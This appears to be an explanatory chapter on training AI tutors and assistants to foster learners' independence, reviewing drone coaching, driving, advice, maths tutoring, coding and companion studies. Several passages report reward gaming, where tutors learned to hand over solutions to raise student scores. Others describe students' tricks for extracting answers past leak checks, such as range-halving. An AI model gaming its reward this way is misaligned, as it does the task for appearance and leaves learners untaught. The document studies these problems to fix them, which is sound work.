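Suppose a developer has built two versions of an assistant that helps Mira with spreadsheets. The first writes every formula for her. While she has it, 95% of her formulas are right, but some months later she gets only 50% right without it. The second gradually reduces its help. She gets 80% right while she is learning, and later gets 75% right alone.

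The developer can give a weight b, between 0 and 1, to her later performance alone, and the remaining 1 − b to her present performance:

reward = (1 − b) × (performance now, with help) + b × (later performance, alone)

The two versions then earn:

- giving answers: 0.95(1 − b) + 0.50b = 0.95 − 0.45b
- fading: 0.80(1 − b) + 0.75b = 0.80 − 0.05b

Fading earns more than giving answers when 0.40b is more than 0.15, so when b is above 0.375. If b is 0.2, fading earns 0.79 and giving answers earns 0.86. If b is 0.5, fading earns 0.775 and giving answers earns 0.725.

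The mathematics doesn't determine b, but one way to choose it is to estimate how often Mira will have to work without the assistant. If she expects to have the assistant for nine formulas out of ten, b is 0.1 and she is better off with the answers. If she is preparing for an exam she must take without an assistant, b is close to 1.

Making the assistant worse could raise a reward for narrowing the gap between Mira's results with and without help, but it can't by itself raise this reward, because worse help lowers the first term.

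It also matters that the later test takes place without the assistant. If the reward measured Mira's work months later but with the assistant still open, it would favour giving answers, because she would get 95% right both now and later. Rewarding later performance can be enough when the person has to make the final decision. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses what information a person considers, as when an AI system picks diagnostic tests and a doctor makes the diagnosis. The algorithm can pick tests the doctor already knows how to use, or more informative ones whose importance the doctor has yet to learn. It is designed only to make decisions accurate, but the more weight it gives to future decisions, the more it favours the informative tests, and the doctor learns from them. Teaching helps the algorithm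 meet its objective because it can't make the diagnosis itself. An assistant that can write the whole formula gets no extra reward for teaching unless the reward includes a test the person takes without the assistant.

### A coach whose reward differs from the learner's

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, in effect set b to 1. Their method, Learning to Coach, trains a program that shares the controls with someone learning to fly a racing drone through a series of gates. The learner's reward is the score they get with the coach's help, so they have good reason to lean on it. The coach's reward is the "value of independence", which is the total score the learner could expect from now on if the coach stopped helping immediately:

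value of independence = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with no help from the coach

Here r₀ is the learner's score now, r₁ is the score one step later, and so on. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later scores count a little less.

The two rewards can conflict, so Wang and colleagues treat coaching as a game between players with different aims. Well-known research on AI assistance instead assumes that the assistant and the person share a goal that the assistant has to work out. Under that assumption, an assistant would have no reason to let a learner crash when the learner would rather not.

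At each moment, the coach decides how much of the steering to take over. For example, if the learner steers at 0.2, an expert autopilot would steer at 0.8, and the coach's share is 0.3, the drone steers at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The autopilot is already trained, so the coach only has to learn when to help and how much.

Calculating the value of independence during training takes a lot of computation, because it depends on what would happen without the coach while the coach is still helping. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced it with the change in the learner's skill, on a scale from 0 (novice) to 1 (expert). If a learner goes from 0.3 to 0.4, the coach receives a reward of 0.1.

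Nobody can observe a person's skill directly, so the researchers trained the coach with simulated learners, whose exact skill was known. With real people, the coach estimates skill from how quickly they fly each part of the course, a simpler method related to knowledge tracing. A simulated novice steers almost at random, while a skilled learner steers much like the autopilot. After each success or failure, the learner's skill may change, with probabilities the researchers chose. Novices gain the most from success, and skilled learners gain more from failure than novices do. The researchers varied the probabilities between training episodes so that the coach would suit different kinds of learners.

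The coach learns from these probabilities when to help less. Suppose a skilled learner has a 10% chance of improving after a success and a 20% chance after a failure. If the coach does little and the learner succeeds half the time, the chance of improving is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the coach helps enough that the learner succeeds 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. But for a novice with a 20% chance of improving after a success and a 5% chance after a failure, the same extra help raises the chance from 0.125 to 0.185. The coach learns to allow failure only because the researchers built a simulator in which failure can be useful, so the method needs a test with real learners.

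### What the proof assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a coach that is better at raising skill is also better at raising the value of independence. Take two coaches whose learners start with the same skills. If one coach makes its learners at least as likely to move up a level as the other does, whatever their current level, then its learners' value of independence, added up over time, will be at least as high on average. The proof assumes that:

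- more skilled learners do at least as well alone, on average, as less skilled ones
- skill never falls
- skill rises by at most one level at a time, up to a top level
- the task score can't be infinitely high or low
- the situations used to test learners alone don't depend on which coach they had

The second assumption, that skill never falls, is the hardest to accept, since a coach that promotes independence is supposed to prevent the loss of skill. The simulator let skill fall, so the proof covers a simpler setting than the one the coach trained in. Wang and colleagues say that further conditions could restore the result when skill can fall. The proof also can't rank two coaches if one is better for novices and the other for advanced learners.

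### The drone-racing study

Wang and colleagues tested the coach with 33 people, most of whom had never flown a drone. Everyone flew two laps of a simulated course alone, practised with one of three coaches for 15 laps (about 40 minutes), and then flew two more laps alone. They only had to steer, because the autopilot controlled the thrust and pitch. One of the other coaches gradually reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The third was a copilot that changed the learner's steering as little as it could while keeping the drone safe and on course. All three gave the same kinds of spoken advice and visual cues.

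| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Fixed fading | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Minimal intervention | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The people trained with Learning to Coach improved reliably on both measures. Those with fixed fading improved reliably only on failures, and those with minimal intervention on neither. This doesn't establish that Learning to Coach is better, because the difference between a reliable gain in one group and an unreliable gain in another can easily be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, the differences all favoured their coach and were fairly large, but none was statistically significant (the p-values ran from 0.09 to 0.16, above the usual threshold of 0.05). With only 11 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

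The study also had no group that practised without a coach, so it can't show whether 15 laps with any of these coaches taught people more than 15 laps alone.

### Steering learners to where help matters most

Several years earlier, Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) had proposed help that leaves room for learning. Its method, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, uses an expert program that can assign a value to every possible action. If the best action is worth 10, the program lets the learner take one worth 9 but may override one worth 3, and it is more likely to override worse mistakes. Learners can therefore make small mistakes and see what follows, while the program prevents most of the large ones. The paper reported much better learning in several domains, including a complex flight control task.

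The method needs nearly perfect values for every action, and it assumes that learners improve in the way a particular reinforcement learning algorithm does. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without both. Their program estimates how well a learner would do from each possible situation with and without help, and uses the difference to estimate how much the learner could gain by practising there. The difference is small in very easy situations, where the learner would succeed anyway, and in very hard ones, where the learner would fail even with help. It is largest in between, in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

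This is the same subtraction that defines need, applied to a moment on a racetrack rather than to a person's life. Proximal State Nudging uses it to decide what to practise, so it steers learners towards the situations where they currently need the most help. It looks at several possible paths and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = w₁ × (average learning potential along the path) + w₂ × (task reward)

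Srivastava and colleagues gave each term a weight of 0.5. In the full method, the program also takes less control where the learning potential is high, so that learners can tell which results are their own. If it normally takes 80% of the control, at a spot with a learning potential of 0.75 it takes 0.8 × (1 − 0.75), or 20%.

The score relies on a prediction that people learn most where help makes the most difference, rather than measuring how they later perform alone. That prediction could be wrong. In a test with simulated students learning to land a spacecraft, those trained using the score later flew better alone than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method, with ordinary shared control or with no help.

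### Racing and parking

Srivastava and colleagues then ran two studies in a driving simulator, each with 30 people, most of them university students. In both, a third of the participants practised alone, a third practised with ordinary shared control (with an autopilot doing 80% of the controlling), and a third practised with Proximal State Nudging.

In the racing study, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more laps alone, and were asked only to finish each as quickly as possible. Those trained with Proximal State Nudging improved their lap times about five times as much as those trained with ordinary shared control. Compared with people who practised alone, they improved more in how smoothly they drove and how closely they followed an expert's route, but significantly less in lap time. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the people who practised alone concentrated on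 speed and neglected other parts of good driving.

Practising alone also led to about twice as many collisions during the practice laps, so the better method depends on b. In a simulator, where a crash does no harm, a racing driver might give later speed nearly all the weight and practise alone. In a real car, what happens during practice matters a great deal, and the driver could reasonably accept slower progress in return for fewer crashes.

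In the parking study, people made two attempts alone, four practice attempts and then four more alone, two of them from a new angle. Proximal State Nudging produced larger gains than either of the other methods, but the statistically strong results were mostly for the new angle, where the gain was more than seven times as large as with ordinary shared control. This is encouraging because real parking spaces vary, and some participants described learning a strategy, such as where to start turning the wheel. Ordinary shared control was still the safest way to practise.

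In both studies, the program used a map of learning potential that the researchers made beforehand from other novices' driving and didn't update as each person improved. The whole experiment took about an hour, so we don't know whether the gains would have lasted until the next day.

### Training advice for accuracy or for learning

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the weighted reward to advice. Participants read about an invented person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. For example, Daniel wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and the choice is between pilates, tai chi and yoga on one side and running, dancing and skipping on the other. For each question, the assistant could do one of four things:

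- give no help
- recommend an answer and explain it
- give only the explanation, such as that pilates helps with flexibility
- offer a recommendation and explanation that the person could click to see

The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help largely at random, then used the results to work out which kind was best in each situation. The reward had the same form as in Mira's example. Present performance was whether the person answered the current question correctly, and later performance was whether they answered a test question on the same concept correctly without AI. The researchers set b to 0 in one version of the assistant, 1 in another, and 0.5 in a third, which they used only in the second of two experiments.

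In both experiments, with 316 and 964 people, users of the version trained for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the first, participants who enjoy thinking hard reached 75% accuracy with it, compared with about 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI system alone. But the researchers gave the program information that a real assistant wouldn't have about whether the AI system's recommendation was right, and it learned to withhold many of the wrong ones. They acknowledge that this was unrealistic.

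Training for learning had much weaker effects. In the first experiment, people who don't particularly enjoy thinking hard did better on the later test if they had used the version trained for learning rather than the one trained for accuracy, but no better than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, which was larger and had more test questions, the six kinds of support produced no reliable differences in learning. The version with b at 0.5 did about as well as the others on both measures, but matching them on learning means little because none of them clearly improved it.

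Harvard's engineering school announced the gains in accuracy but left out the weak results for learning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest several reasons for those results. The second experiment had fewer practice questions, and the program's explanations taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences. Reinforcement learning can also choose only among the kinds of advice it is given, and researchers knew of hardly any that reliably teach people while they make decisions.

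### Withholding advice so that people keep listening

An assistant can also learn to hold back so that users don't start ignoring its help, rather than to make them more independent. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) starts from the problem of a car that repeatedly warns its driver of collisions in the driver's own garage. After enough needless warnings, the driver may ignore one that matters.

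In the model, a person follows advice with a probability that changes over time. If the person would have been right anyway, the advice was unnecessary and the probability falls by 30%. Three unnecessary pieces of advice in a row lower it from 1 to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If the advice prevents a mistake, the probability rises. The assistant's reward depends only on whether the person's decisions are correct, now and in the future.

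Steyvers and Mayer simulated a person who was always right in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's best strategy was to give advice only in the unfamiliar situations. In one run of 100 decisions, the person got 91% right with this strategy, compared with 85% when the assistant always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The simulated assistant's advice was never wrong.

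This assistant and Buçinca's version trained for learning both sometimes withhold an answer. But Steyvers and Mayer's simulated person never learns, so without the assistant they will be right only 30% of the time in unfamiliar situations, however long they have worked with it. Withholding advice keeps them receptive to advice they will always need. That is a sensible aim for a collision warning, since drivers shouldn't have to learn by crashing, but it means an assistant's restraint isn't evidence that its users are becoming independent. Testing how people perform after the assistant is withdrawn would distinguish the two designs.

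### Why these cases are manageable

The drone coach had several advantages that an assistant for everyday life would lack. Everyone agrees on what counts as a faster lap or a missed gate, so the learner's performance has a clear score. A simulator let the researchers run 4,096 drones at once and train the coach in about six and a half hours on a single graphics card. They could also switch the coach off for a lap and see within a few minutes how well a real learner flew alone.

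Buçinca and colleagues had a scored task and quick tests, but they chose not to use a simulator. In a later version of their paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they argue that researchers understand too little about how people make decisions with AI to simulate those decisions faithfully. For example, many had assumed that explanations would help people judge when to trust an AI system, but they generally don't, so a program trained on that assumption would have learned something false.

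Using real people limited the amount of data. The 142 participants each made 24 decisions, with some kind of help or none, for a total of 3,408. The program distinguished 64 situations and four kinds of help, which leaves an average of about 13 decisions for each combination. Each person also answered only nine test questions without AI. This is very little data for learning which help teaches which people, and may partly explain why learning was so much harder to improve than accuracy.

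A developer who can't wait for a later test might reward the behaviour that a theory of learning recommends. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) does this for a program that decides when students may use generative AI. The program earns a large reward when a student completes the current task and loses a little for each step. Other parts of the reward come from theories about how students monitor their own thinking, how much they can attend to at once, and when failure helps them learn. The program gets feedback almost immediately, but the reward depends on the theories being right. For example, a reward based on Wood's rule of helping more after each failure would have relied on a result that didn't replicate.

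Mira's spreadsheet work has some of the drone coach's advantages. A program can check her formulas, and the assistant could occasionally leave her to write one alone. But the developer would have to wait months to find out what she remembered, and any simulation of her would rely on guesses about how she learns and forgets. Before anyone could simulate her career decision or her loneliness, someone would have to decide what counted as a good result.

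Both Wang's and Srivastava's groups suggest trying their ideas next in computer programming. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can vary its help by supplying part of a word, a line or a whole function, much as a driving program varies its share of the steering. Tests can also score the code. It would be harder to simulate a programmer who learns from some of that help and merely copies the rest.

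## Can language models be trained to build independence?

The drone coach only had to decide how much of the steering to take over, but a tutor built on a language model has to decide what to say. Training it therefore requires a student who can read its messages and reply. Researchers mostly use a second language model as the student because it is cheap and always available, but a tutor trained this way may learn to help language models rather than people.

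### Rewarding a tutor when its student succeeds

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to tutor in mathematics. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played the student and worked on problems that it normally solved between 1% and 60% of the time. After a dialogue of up to 16 turns, the student answered the problem several times. Other language models then judged whether the tutor had been helpful and whether it had leaked the solution. The reward for the whole dialogue was:

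reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the share of the student's final answers that are correct, and r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the dialogue and 0 otherwise. The tutor therefore loses λ only when a judge rejects the dialogue.

Suppose the student gets 95% of its answers right if the tutor states the solution, and 65% right if the tutor only gives hints. With λ at 0, stating the solution earns 0.95 and hinting earns 0.65. With λ at 0.5, stating the solution earns 0.45 and hinting still earns 0.65.

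The researchers trained versions of the tutor with different penalties and tried each on 500 new problems:

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's solve rate | Dialogues that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
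| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution away three times as often as before. With the largest penalty it rarely did, and the student's solve rate still rose nearly twice as much as with the untrained tutor. The figures don't change smoothly from row to row, so the small differences are probably due to chance. Holding back the solution isn't enough to make a good tutor. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model specialised for teaching, gave it away in 0.9% of dialogues but raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points.

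The final test is the weak point, because the student answers the same problem with the whole dialogue still in view and can copy any solution the tutor has written. The student's weights, the numbers that store what a language model has learned, also never change, so it keeps nothing once the conversation is gone. The solve rate therefore measures how useful the conversation is to someone who can reread it. This is like testing Mira on a formula while her chat with the assistant is still on the screen. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a later test on different problems, and that they didn't try the tutor with real students.

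### A test with the tutor's words hidden

Two of the same researchers later designed a harder test with Manu Kapur, the learning scientist behind productive failure. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, give the student a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. They also hide everything the tutor wrote, so the student can consult only its own side of the conversation. The tutor's reward depends on how much of the room for improvement the student has used:

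gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

A student that goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

This test did not stop the tutor from giving solutions away. A version trained on the gain alone did so in 61% of dialogues. The student gained about as much from copying the solution as from working it out, presumably because anything it had copied into its own messages was still there to read. Giving the solution away no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it.

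Macina and colleagues therefore added two conditions. If the tutor says anything false or hands over the solution, it gets a fixed penalty however much the student gained. In their smallest model, this reduced handovers from 61% to 31% of dialogues, with almost the same student gain (0.25 compared with 0.23). The largest model handed over the solution in 9% of dialogues, the same as before training, while student gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Each version in the comparison was trained only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

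The researchers also ran the first project's tutor through their new test. By their judge's standards, it gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from. The first project had measured 29.3% for that same starting model. The two projects used different judges and instructions, so leak rates can be compared only within a study. The 5.4% above is therefore not very reassuring.

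The more interesting result is that training changed how the tutor taught. The reward didn't specify any teaching technique, but requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. When the student model explains a step, the reasoning stays in its messages, where it can use it later. The same requests may help human students for a different reason, because explaining a step makes them think.

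This test improves on the first, but it is still closer to an exam with notes, taken straight after the lesson, than to unassisted performance months later. Macina and colleagues also tested their tutors on simulated students and recorded lessons, not in a classroom.

### How lifelike is a simulated student?

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of language-model tutors, points out that training and evaluation both depend on a believable simulated student. If the student is easy to exploit, training can reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing.

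The usual way to simulate a student is to describe one to a capable language model and ask it to play the part. This works badly because a model that can solve a problem has trouble failing at it in the way a particular person would. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained simulators on the records of real learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. One learner's records are too few to train a model, so the researchers first trained on many learners' records together and then adjusted a copy to each of 60 individuals.

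They measured two abilities. Fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces what the real learner did. Responsiveness is how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. For chess, the results were:

| Simulator | Chose the real player's move | Corrected a mistake after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 playing the part | 23% | 72% |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves but can't read guidance | 45% | 27% |

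The simulator's fidelity can be checked against the moves real players made, but its responsiveness to guidance can't. A language model wrote the chess guidance for the study, so there is no record of how those players would have reacted to it. Responsiveness is instead scored by whether the simulator finds the move the guidance was steering towards. People often miss hints, so a simulated player that follows 91% of them is easy to teach but not necessarily realistic, and a tutor trained on it may learn to rely too much on a single hint.

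Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a real player's mistake, the simulated player chose again, and a chess engine scored the improvement. Eight chess players rated comments from this tutor and two others without knowing which tutor had written them. They found 90.5% of its comments free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They also rated its guidance slightly better, at 3.31 out of 5 compared with 2.99 and 3.08.

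The simulator doesn't account for all of this result. The winning reward also included a check that penalised comments for misdescribing the board and another that scored teaching style, and the GPT-5.4 version had neither. The gain in accuracy may come largely from the first check. The raters judged only the comments, and nobody measured whether players improved. Training for independence would most need to simulate how learners acquire, keep and forget knowledge over time, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

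*PEARL* (2026) instead lets developers set a simulated student's knowledge, habits of thought and ability to learn. Its reward covers emotional support as well as correctness and teaching, but that support is encouragement during a lesson, so the reward doesn't measure whether a lonely person can manage without an assistant.

### Keeping answers back

Training makes a tutor less likely to leak a solution but doesn't prevent it, and real students work hard to extract one. Some researchers therefore check each reply before the student sees it. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) tested such checks on 599 replies from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. A panel of language models had judged that 181 gave too much away. The strictest check brought this to zero, but only by replacing 581 of the 599 replies with stock messages, and the panel's helpfulness score fell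 from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale of 1 to 2. In a later test with 480 deliberate attempts to extract solutions, a check reduced leaks from 42 to 8. Half of the remaining leaks came from one trick, in which the student finds a number by repeatedly halving its possible range.

A student can still get around a tutor that checks only one conversation at a time by opening a new chat, rewording the problem, or asking for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) describes a system that records the steps the tutor has already revealed to each learner and withholds a reply if the learner could combine it with earlier ones to reach the final answer. On 60 problems, this cut leaks through versions with different numbers from 58% to 8% with one language model and from 100% to 18% with another. Learners who weren't trying to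 cheat still completed 98% of the problems.

But Renkl and Atkinson recommend giving beginners worked solutions with different numbers, so a system that treats these as leaks will sometimes block good teaching. Kadir and Muttineni and colleagues showed that software can withhold an answer, but neither study measured whether this helps students learn.

### Writing only the predictable part

A tutor can hold back the answer to a problem that has a single answer, but a programmer is often choosing among several reasonable programs. An assistant that guesses wrong can write a lot of code that the programmer then has to repair. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Empower to train a coding assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

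Empowerment, in this research, means a person's influence over future outcomes. The standard definition uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later state)

The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If someone has eight possible actions and each reliably leads to a different result, their empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If all eight lead to the same result, it is 0.

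This is hard to calculate for a program with thousands of possible continuations, so Ellis and colleagues use a limit that is easier to estimate. A programmer's next word can't influence the program by more than the uncertainty about what that word will be. If practically everyone would type a closing bracket, typing it gives the programmer no influence, and the assistant might as well do it. Empower builds its training examples like this:

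1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows.
3. Multiply the probabilities together, one token at a time, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and no further.

In symbols, the assistant learns to write the largest number of tokens, i, for which

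−log₂ (probability of the next i tokens) < η

When η is 0.32, the threshold is a probability of about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.50, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.45. Only the last product is below the threshold, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Empower is cheap because it needs no ratings from users. In tests where a language model played the programmer, one assistant trained with Empower more than doubled the share of competition problems solved, compared with the best alternative. The programs in the training data also came from a language model, so neither the training data nor these tests involved human programmers.

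Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without that training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Participants did not know which was which.

| | Empower | Capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
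| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would rather use Empower. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's, so some participants may have preferred it because its suggestions were shorter. The study did not compare it with an equally brief assistant.

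The people in the study also used a much less cautious version than the one in the simulations. Its η was 4, which lowers the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.06. If every token had a probability of 0.95, the simulated version would learn to stop after four tokens and this one after 54. Ellis and colleagues chose it because people in a pilot study liked it. It is unclear how well this version still follows the idea of stopping at a real choice.

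### Why empowerment isn't independence

Suppose Mira can reliably produce any of eight kinds of report with the assistant and any of four without it. Her empowerment is 3 bits with the assistant and 2 bits without. A year later, the assistant has improved and she has stopped practising, so she can produce sixteen kinds with it and only two alone. Her empowerment has risen to 4 bits with the assistant and fallen to 1 bit without it. Training that maximises her empowerment while she has the assistant would reward this outcome.

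A developer could come closer to measuring independence by calculating empowerment with the assistant switched off. But the measure would still count the outcomes a person could bring about, including ones they don't want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that the standard measure ignores whether people reach their goals and the limits on their ability to work out what to do. Someone facing a control panel with a hundred switches would score high on empowerment even if they had no idea what the switches do.

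Empower has a further problem with beginners, because text counts as predictable if a language model can predict it, even if the user couldn't. The assistant would write a loop both for an experienced programmer, who gains little from typing another one, and for someone in their second week, who would learn from writing it. Unpredictable text also isn't always important. Variable names, for example, are hard to guess but rarely matter.

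Ellis and colleagues measured which assistant people liked and whose suggestions they accepted, but did not test what people could do afterwards without it. The method may still be good for programmers' judgement, which most training neglects, because it leaves more of the decisions to them. Sharma and colleagues selected replies using the kind of model developers use to predict people's preferences, and found that this neither reduced disempowering replies nor increased them much. They suggest building empowerment into the training signal such models provide. Developers who do this will have to decide whether empowerment means a person's influence with the assistant or without it.

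### Study modes

AI products already in use get much of their teaching behaviour from instructions. ChatGPT's study mode, launched in 2025, uses hidden instructions telling the ordinary model to guide the user through a problem, check their understanding and give them practice. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI said it planned to train this behaviour into its main models later. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* notes that instructions are quicker to revise but can give inconsistent results. Anthropic's Claude has a similar Learning Mode, which asks follow-up questions and encourages reflection. Google's Guided Learning uses step-by-step hints and open-ended questions, according to *Our Approach to AI in Learning*. Google has also gone beyond instructions by building LearnLM into Gemini itself, according to Google Cloud.

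The best randomised evidence on one of these modes, Guided Learning, comes from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial there with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and the rest carried on as usual. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 60th percentile, although the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from almost zero to 0.49.

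The trial tested the lesson format as much as the software. Teachers set the goals, put pupils in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. In Liu and colleagues' study, where participants worked alone with GPT-5, 61% used it mainly for answers. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more from the trial than those who most needed help.

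In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI reports early results from a trial in which it gave more than 300 college students either study mode or ordinary online resources, with no AI, before two exams. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

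Neither trial compared a study mode with the ordinary chatbot, so they can't show that the guidance caused the benefit. An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with ChatGPT and some without any AI. All the students were tested without AI immediately afterwards and again a week later. The group that had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second.

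Most of the students who used AI worked with it, typically by asking for explanations, and they kept their gains. For the few who had it do the work for them, the gains faded. The students chose how to use AI, so this contrast is only suggestive. But it raises the possibility that a study mode mainly helps people who would otherwise have asked for the answer, and they are the least likely to switch it on.

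An AI tutor can also make students do worse. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised access to an AI tutor among 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students took part much less in the course's online activities. The estimate across all courses was smaller and less certain. The tutor may have drawn students away from activities that were teaching them more. Unlike the study modes above, it was a tool for particular courses, but a study mode could have the same effect.

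*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, counted in November 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March, but only five of the new ones tested AI for students in American schools.

### Training across many sessions

During training, the share of moves in which Macina and colleagues' tutor asked students to work independently fell to zero, though a good teacher would keep asking. The researchers attribute this to the length of the training episodes, which each covered a single problem. Fading, or gradually withdrawing help, benefits students on later problems, which the training episodes didn't include.

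Suppose leaving Mira to write one formula alone lowers her score on it from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises her score on every later formula by 0.05. If training ends after that formula, leaving her alone lowers her total score by 0.2, and the assistant learns not to do it. If training continues for nine more formulas, her later scores rise by a total of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, for a net gain of 0.25. Training would have to include at least five later formulas for the assistant to learn to let her work alone.

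None of these projects trained a general assistant across many sessions with the same person. Muttineni and colleagues' system stores information about each learner between sessions, but uses it only to determine what to withhold.

OpenAI's plans come closest to training models to build independence. The company is developing a set of measurements that track the same learners over time, and is studying them with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. It intends to use the results to improve its models. Many of the measurements come from the students' conversations with ChatGPT, such as how long they persist with a hard problem and how well they recall earlier material. A student could do well on all of these and still struggle without ChatGPT. Exam results, which OpenAI plans to include where schools provide them, would be better evidence of what students can do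 on their own.

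## Can an assistant be trained to lead people back to each other?

A tutor succeeds when the student can solve the problem alone, but Mira's loneliness would ease only if she had people to call. Her evening conversations with the assistant might help her find those people, make no difference, or take up time she could have spent meeting them.

### Relief for an evening

Talking to an AI companion can make someone feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people rate their loneliness before and after one of several activities. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, after 15 minutes loneliness had dropped by 20 percentage points among people who chatted with an AI companion and by 19 among those who talked to a person. It didn't drop among those who watched YouTube or did nothing. People also underestimated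 how much the companion would help.

The researchers traced the relief mainly to feeling heard, which mattered more than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. In a further week-long experiment, people felt better after each day's chat. But De Freitas (2026) acknowledges in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

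A longer trial found no lasting benefit from chatting with a supportive chatbot. In the trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a first-year student they didn't know, chat with a bot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a student were less lonely at the end, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood on the day but did no more for their loneliness than journaling.

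These results are compatible because the first experiments measured how lonely people felt at that moment, while the student trial used a general questionnaire about feeling left out or lacking companionship. An assistant could cheer Mira up every evening and still leave her with too few friends. The student trial may also have slightly favoured the human partners. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

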